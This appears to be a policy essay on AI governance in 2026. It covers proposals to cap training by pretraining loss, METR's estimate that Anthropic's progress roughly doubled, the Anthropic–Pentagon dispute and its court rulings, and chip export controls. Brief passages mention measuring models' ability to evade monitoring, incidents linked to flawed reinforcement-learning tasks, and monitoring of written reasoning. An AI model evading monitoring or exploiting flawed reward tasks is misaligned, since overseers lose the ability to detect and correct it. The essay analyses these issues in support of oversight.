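Companies that want to agree on where to stop need a way to measure their progress. Governments have mostly used training compute, but this can miss improvements in method. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, often far less. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed tracking pretraining loss instead of compute and included OpenAI's own figures.

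Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the published figure is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on some of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when loss fell to about 0.76, a typical probability of about 47%.

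Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%, but he did not know what they would be. He also expected the safety of such models to become harder to check. He therefore wanted developers to adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measures, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

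The most obvious difficulty is that companies' scores are not comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 110 tokens and the other into 140. Their scores are 0.91 and 0.71, and only the second looks close to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that difference. The companies would still have to test their models on the same text, and so far each has tested on its own private code.

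Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called the proposal valuable and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), summarised them:

- Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
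- A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and get around the limit at almost no cost.
- If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous, because flaws in the tasks used for reinforcement learning had contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection is the most damaging, because a limit on loss alone could permit the more capable of two models. But Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements", so the two men agreed on more than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan wanted to add three: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also favoured placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would otherwise report for themselves how close they were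 to their own limits.

The exchange led both companies to publish their loss curves, which they had kept secret before 22 November. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's would help competitors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic to publish too. Kaplan did so within two weeks, saying he was "responding in kind". This is unusually clear evidence that a concession at one company prompted one at another. As of early December, however, neither company had adopted a limit.

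### Was development slowing?

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. On 5 November, the Associated Press reported METR's assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

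From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details the main estimate, which uses an index that combines many tests of ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

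The headline estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. The tests also cover well-specified tasks better than the messy ones that make up much of real work. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

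Most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's September essay, and all of it came before the November delay. The figure is therefore weak evidence for critics who might accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy for speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown. The estimate also suggests how much a slowdown has to overcome. At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic makes 1.9 years of old-style progress in a year. If it stopped completely for six weeks and then resumed at the same speed, it would still make about 1.7 years of such progress.

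OpenAI's loss figures support the same conclusion. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's threshold of 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that its method of measurement caused the sudden bend in the curve. The acceleration also began before any of the pauses, so it can't show whether they worked.

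Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, up from the previous record of 169. That gain equals more than four months of progress at the usual rate, and Epoch judged it to be above the earlier trend. Anthropic had built the model before it delayed the next one. But if the pauses of July and September had slowed the field much, one might have expected scores to fall below the trend by November, and they didn't.

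METR's work is also relevant to whether companies will know when to slow down. In August Anthropic published an assessment of the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public version of the assessment understated how fast development was accelerating. A company that judges for itself whether it has reached a limit may therefore recognize the limit late, even if it is trying to be honest.

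### Why the companies slowed down at all

The summer pauses are the easiest to explain, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused while investigating what their models had done. Employees of Google and Meta signed the same letter in July, but the two companies known to have paused were the two that had disclosed incidents. OpenAI had also promised that if a model reached its highest risk category, it would stop development until it had better controls. Beatrice Nolan reported that several outside experts thought OpenAI's incident might have met that condition, though OpenAI did not confirm this. The incidents are probably enough to explain these pauses without the letter.

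The July incident at OpenAI explains Anthropic's later behaviour less well. In September Amodei said that the incident and the speed at which AI was improving AI had convinced him that AI development must slow. But in June, before the incident, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. The incident may have made a slowdown seem more urgent to Amodei and easier to defend in public, but the company was already moving toward one.

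Judging by these dates, Coxon's resignation probably affected when executives spoke, and how many people listened, more than what they proposed. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared days after more than 100 million people had seen Coxon, a former employee, accuse his company of gambling with their lives. He may have published sooner or written more bluntly because of it. But he did not list the resignation among his reasons, and his plan built on what Anthropic had been advocating since June. His promise about outside evaluators also extended work that was already happening, since METR had started at Anthropic on 12 August, almost a month before Coxon resigned.

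Staff also influence executives in ways the public doesn't see. In his second essay, Amodei writes that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is the bargaining power Belfield describes, exercised through hiring instead of protest. Amodei's claim is plausible because the companies compete for the same few people, but he is describing his own strategy and gives no figures.

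Staff and executives agreed on so much in 2026 that it is hard to separate their influence, so the clearest test is where they disagreed. Coxon thought neither company should be racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Amodei still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. The companies have not changed their position on that question, and have gone only about as far as their leaders already wanted to go.

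Commercial motives are also involved. Karpf argued that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Rules that slow everyone tend to protect whoever is ahead. That could help explain why Anthropic wants limits on the whole industry, but not why it would delay its own model, which puts its lead at risk. Anthropic announced the delay only after its shares had begun trading, so it did not use the delay to attract buyers for them. But better protection for model weights has commercial value, because the weights are among the company's most valuable assets.

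Politics may have affected the timing too. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay that set out his principles for federal legislation, about five weeks before a new Congress was due to meet. A company that has just accepted a delay is more persuasive when it asks lawmakers to impose similar limits on its competitors. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if necessary. Extending it while OpenAI pulled ahead would be much harder to explain as self-interest.

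## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a refusal meets government purchasing power

Google employees had to persuade their managers to give up a Pentagon contract in 2018, but at Anthropic the chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon's terms himself in February 2026. A company whose management backs a refusal should have more bargaining power than any group of its engineers, so the Anthropic dispute is a good test of what refusing a very large customer can achieve.

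### How government purchasing steers suppliers

Some of the conditions for winning a government contract add safeguards. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects. In June 2025 Claude, its family of AI models, received the highest level of approval for unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also tested each new version of Claude before approving it for use. Judge Rita Lin described this vetting and testing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These checks mainly protect the government's data and systems, and do little for people whom the government might use AI to watch or attack.

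A large buyer can also put the same clause into all its contracts, so a company that rejects the clause loses that whole market. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to all his department's contracts for AI services. Such a clause overrides the supplier's own list of forbidden uses, which matters a lot where the law is out of date. Beatrice Nolan reports that, according to legal experts, US authorities may already buy Americans' personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

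The harshest measure is to exclude a supplier, which usually requires giving the company notice and a chance to respond first. Two security laws let the Pentagon move faster by designating the company a supply chain risk. Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems.

A designation also affects other contractors. For instance, a firm that built a planning tool for the Army on Claude must rebuild it on another model or give up the work. The excluded supplier loses that firm's business as well as the government's.

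### The $200 million contract and its two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into more of its work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, gave an example of such warfare: a system that identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike by itself.

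Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy, so it relied on the Pentagon's promises to observe the two prohibitions. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it thought Anthropic was the wrong choice.

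Two episodes made the Pentagon less willing to trust the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to phone them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

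### The breakdown of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors to choose from and that none would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, which contradicted the second threat's premise that the military needed it.

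Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. Yet Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement.

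He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under both security laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never completed the contract. On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

### OpenAI's deal and the reaction to it

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, but it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post and accepted the "any lawful purpose" clause. Musk's xAI also accepted the clause. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

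The deal caused a customer boycott, a senior employee's resignation, and dissent among OpenAI's staff. Altman apologized and called it "sloppy and opportunistic", but he promised only to renegotiate parts of it.

OpenAI has published only part of the contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Beatrice Nolan in May that, based on that part, OpenAI seemed to have "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though he warned that unpublished clauses might undermine it. The backlash may have helped secure or strengthen this guarantee. But before it signed, OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's concerns, so it might have asked for some protection anyway.

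The Pentagon's terms for buying AI loosened with each company that signed. Until early 2026, its usage terms with Anthropic banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI's contract seems to rule out some surveillance but otherwise allow any lawful use. Experts say Google's late-April contract puts no enforceable limit on the Pentagon.

Staff at competing companies supported Anthropic in court. In California, 38 people who work on AI at major companies argued in a brief that the penalties would discourage professionals from openly debating AI's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a separate brief in Washington. Judge Lin cited the California brief when she found that the penalties would deter others from speaking, but the government hadn't disputed that point, so the brief probably changed little.

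The Pentagon lost little because OpenAI was ready to take over and Claude stayed available during the handover. The refusal may have had more effect on particular systems that contractors had built on Claude and now had to adapt.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In his view, voters choose a president to command the armed forces, and nobody elected the executives of an AI company. There is also a practical worry that, if Anthropic's leaders did expect a phone call before granting an exception, an officer in the middle of an operation might have had to wait for a private company to answer. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's warning about the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

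Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a supplier can still decline to sell its product for purposes it considers unsafe or undemocratic. This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, since a manufacturer knows better than its customers when its product is unreliable. It is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it mainly objected that the law permits too much surveillance, and in a democracy legislators are ordinarily responsible for fixing that.

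Hegseth weakened his own case when he said he had plenty of other vendors. A supplier that the Pentagon can easily replace cannot veto military operations, and can only refuse to let its own product be used for policies it dislikes.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about what else the government could do to a company that had refused.

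### The California ruling

Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The designation she reviewed was based on the 2010 law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

The judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech had been a substantial motive for the penalties. The government could still have won by proving that it would have imposed the same penalties without the speech.

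Much of the evidence of motive came from government documents. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company's limits had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody recorded a supply chain concern until the negotiations became public. Michael was also willing to sign a contract the day after the designation, which made it even harder to believe that he thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

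Lin also rejected the designation on other grounds:

- The law of 2010 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.
- Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. She found no sign that he had.
- Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the government penalised it, unless there was a real emergency.
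- No law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded this.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to installed models, he discussed only the risk of it tampering with a future version. Lin saw this as a sign that officials had decided on the penalty before looking for reasons.

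Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. But Lin still barred agencies from carrying out the order because she had found it retaliatory.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The government made the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under that law, and it upheld this one on 25 September by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Neomi Rao. Karen Henderson dissented.

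Much depended on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that neither definition requires a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

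The rest of the majority's reasoning followed from that reading. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company couldn't access a model once it was installed, but the Pentagon would have to install new versions because it could not rely on AI "trapped in amber". Each new version would give Anthropic another chance to build in its own limits. Hegseth could therefore reasonably choose a "clean break" over examining each contractor's use of Claude separately.

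One of those refusals is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the California court, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into Claude's restrictions in 2025 because they were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the record contained no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and that Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond afterwards.

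Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The words around it describe sabotage and malice, so she read it as covering only deliberate subversion through deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

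Her warning points to a problem with the majority's definitions. Almost every software licence forbids something, and the majority would count a vendor that builds such a limit into its product as controlling the product so as to decline some uses. The law still requires the Pentagon to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but these requirements restrain it little if judges defer heavily on both findings.

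The majority's concern about unpredictability also applies to other companies' models. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to refuse some requests, and they replace older models with new versions.

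| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Practical effect | Blocks the ban across government and the ban on all business with military contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it |

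Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted.

Each is partly right. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its clearance, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the refusal set off the exclusion. But the refusal alone does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military contractor instead of letting one contract lapse. If Anthropic had refused quietly, it would probably have lost the Pentagon's business but escaped the worst of the penalties.

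### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic risked losing much more than the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year if the $200 million was spread evenly over two years. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Most of the pressure came from the effect on other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic to ask how the penalties would affect them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

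Anthropic prepared that estimate for a lawsuit and assumed that all the penalties would stay in force. Lin suspended several of them within a month. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, it described the stakes as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The refusal was expensive, but it did not cripple the company. Anthropic still says that the designation has cost it billions in lost business, but the government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute, and Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn.

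The government also narrowed its claims. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that the designation under the older law would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon. The Pentagon could forbid the second use separately. On X, Hegseth had announced far broader restrictions.

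The government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company began offering Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that government employees and contractors were still using Claude after Lin's first order. Relations remained poor in other respects, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

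Anthropic's position at the Pentagon has been worse since September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work.

### What the refusal won

Anthropic did not have to supply Claude for the two uses it opposed, but it did not win the same limits across the military, because the Pentagon can now use other companies' models for any lawful purpose. The refusal probably didn't cause these looser terms, since Hegseth had ordered them seven weeks earlier. If Anthropic had signed, the Pentagon could have used Claude for any lawful purpose too.

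The two limits also differed in practical value. A Google researcher told Beatrice Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run on devices such as drones, so a ban on autonomous weapons would mostly affect later systems. A ban on mass surveillance could matter immediately, because the data is already for sale. OpenAI's apparent guarantee covers part of mass surveillance. If OpenAI got that guarantee because Anthropic's public refusal angered OpenAI's customers and staff, it may be the refusal's most useful effect on another company's contract.

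The dispute also showed that the effect of procurement depends on what the buyer wants. The department had insisted on security tests for Claude, then used its purchasing power to remove limits on how it could use the model. Hegseth could instead have ordered every AI contract to require human control over lethal strikes, and suppliers would have had the same commercial reasons to accept.

For other suppliers, the lawsuits have made the government's purchasing power look stronger at the Pentagon and weaker elsewhere. Lin's ruling should make officials more cautious about punishing a company across the whole government or criticising its opinions while doing so. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Pentagon a way to exclude a company that openly insists on limits, as long as officials can present the decision as one about a contract term. CCIA expects the uncertainty to make commercial technology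 firms warier of defence work. A company that already depends on the Pentagon may stop asking for limits.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, and that congressional debate records show that Congress had different threats in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and judges may be more reluctant to intervene in a dispute about military technology.

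The case was still open in mid-November. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could no longer use the 2018 law to exclude a supplier for openly insisting on limits. But it could still require an "any lawful purpose" clause in every contract and buy from companies that accept it.

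## Export controls on chips and on models

The Pentagon's purchasing terms affect only companies that want to sell to the military or its contractors. Export controls apply more widely, because any company needs a government licence to send a controlled product abroad, whoever its customers are. Since 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep advanced AI chips from China, and in June 2026 it also used them on two of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls.

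### Why compute can be controlled

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models. Officials can measure compute and check the figures a company gives them. A few firms dominate the key steps in making chips: Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

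A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. To predict a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which accounts for 2 of the 6. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which accounts for the other 4.

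Take a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10¹³):

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model would face the Act's stricter duties. California's law on frontier AI would not apply, because the model would fall well below that law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

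The same figure shows how much hardware the developer needs. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would train the model in about 69 days. They would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and draw roughly as much power as a small town, which is hard to hide from a government looking for such projects.

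### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the test for connection speed, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes much more slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of that kind of memory and blacklisted 140 more companies.

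The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, covered almost the whole world. It exempted close allies from most limits, capped the number of chips that other countries could buy, and for the first time controlled the weights of the most powerful models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It argued that the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

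Policy on China changed even faster. The government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25%.

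By then Beijing was also restricting the trade. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and they held up imports of the H200. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though Washington still allowed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

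Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were not allowed to buy, as long as the hardware was outside China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how the government moved to stop this. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported the tightening on 17 November, as Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping. BIS issued the rule two days later. It treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get licences or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

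In December 2026, the United States was letting some fairly powerful chips into China while making it harder for Chinese companies to use similar chips elsewhere. The two policies make sense together only if the government cared more about where American chips earned money than about how much compute Chinese developers got, or if different officials wanted different things.

These reversals weaken the controls. Chinese companies keep the chips they buy while the rules are relaxed, even after the rules tighten again. And because they can't count on the relaxation lasting, they still have reason to invest in domestic suppliers.

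### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The companies that the controls target say that limited access to computing power has held them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In December 2025 DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model acknowledged that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research.

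DeepSeek made its admission in a paper meant to promote the model, where it had little to gain by drawing attention to a weakness. This makes the admission more credible, even though blaming a chip shortage is a convenient way to excuse a weaker model and helps a company that wants support from Beijing.

Estimates of the compute gap are consistent with what these companies say. Epoch AI researchers found in 2025 that about 75% of the AI supercomputing performance they could identify was in the United States and about 15% in China. Their data covered only a small part of the world's total, though, and owners of smuggled chips don't disclose them. American companies have far more money to spend on chips, so China would probably have had less compute than the United States even without the controls.

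Many chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

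SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. An ordinary frontier training run needs far fewer, since 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about a month at the rate in the earlier example. The controls can't prevent Chinese companies from training a large model, but they can limit how many experiments the companies run and how many customers they serve.

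Smuggling is also evidence that the controls matter, since Chinese buyers wouldn't pay smugglers or rent chips in Malaysia if they could get what they needed at home. The response to the new rental rule is further evidence. By 5 December, just over two weeks after BIS issued the rule, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and running them for customers abroad.

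Enforcement depends heavily on the sellers, because a government can easily see a large data centre but needs staff and cooperation to find out which company is using it through an intermediary. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) links the announcement to pressure from both parties in Congress, which had grown after a personal scandal led Huang to resign briefly that month. Lawmakers also accused the Commerce Department of lax enforcement.

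China's most important domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of these chips that year. If that was right, smugglers had brought a comparable number of better chips into China in 2024. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output and the quality of its chips were growing faster. The government and McGuire both favoured controls, and forecasts like these quickly go out of date. Still, Huawei can't buy the best chipmaking machines, so it has to use older ones.

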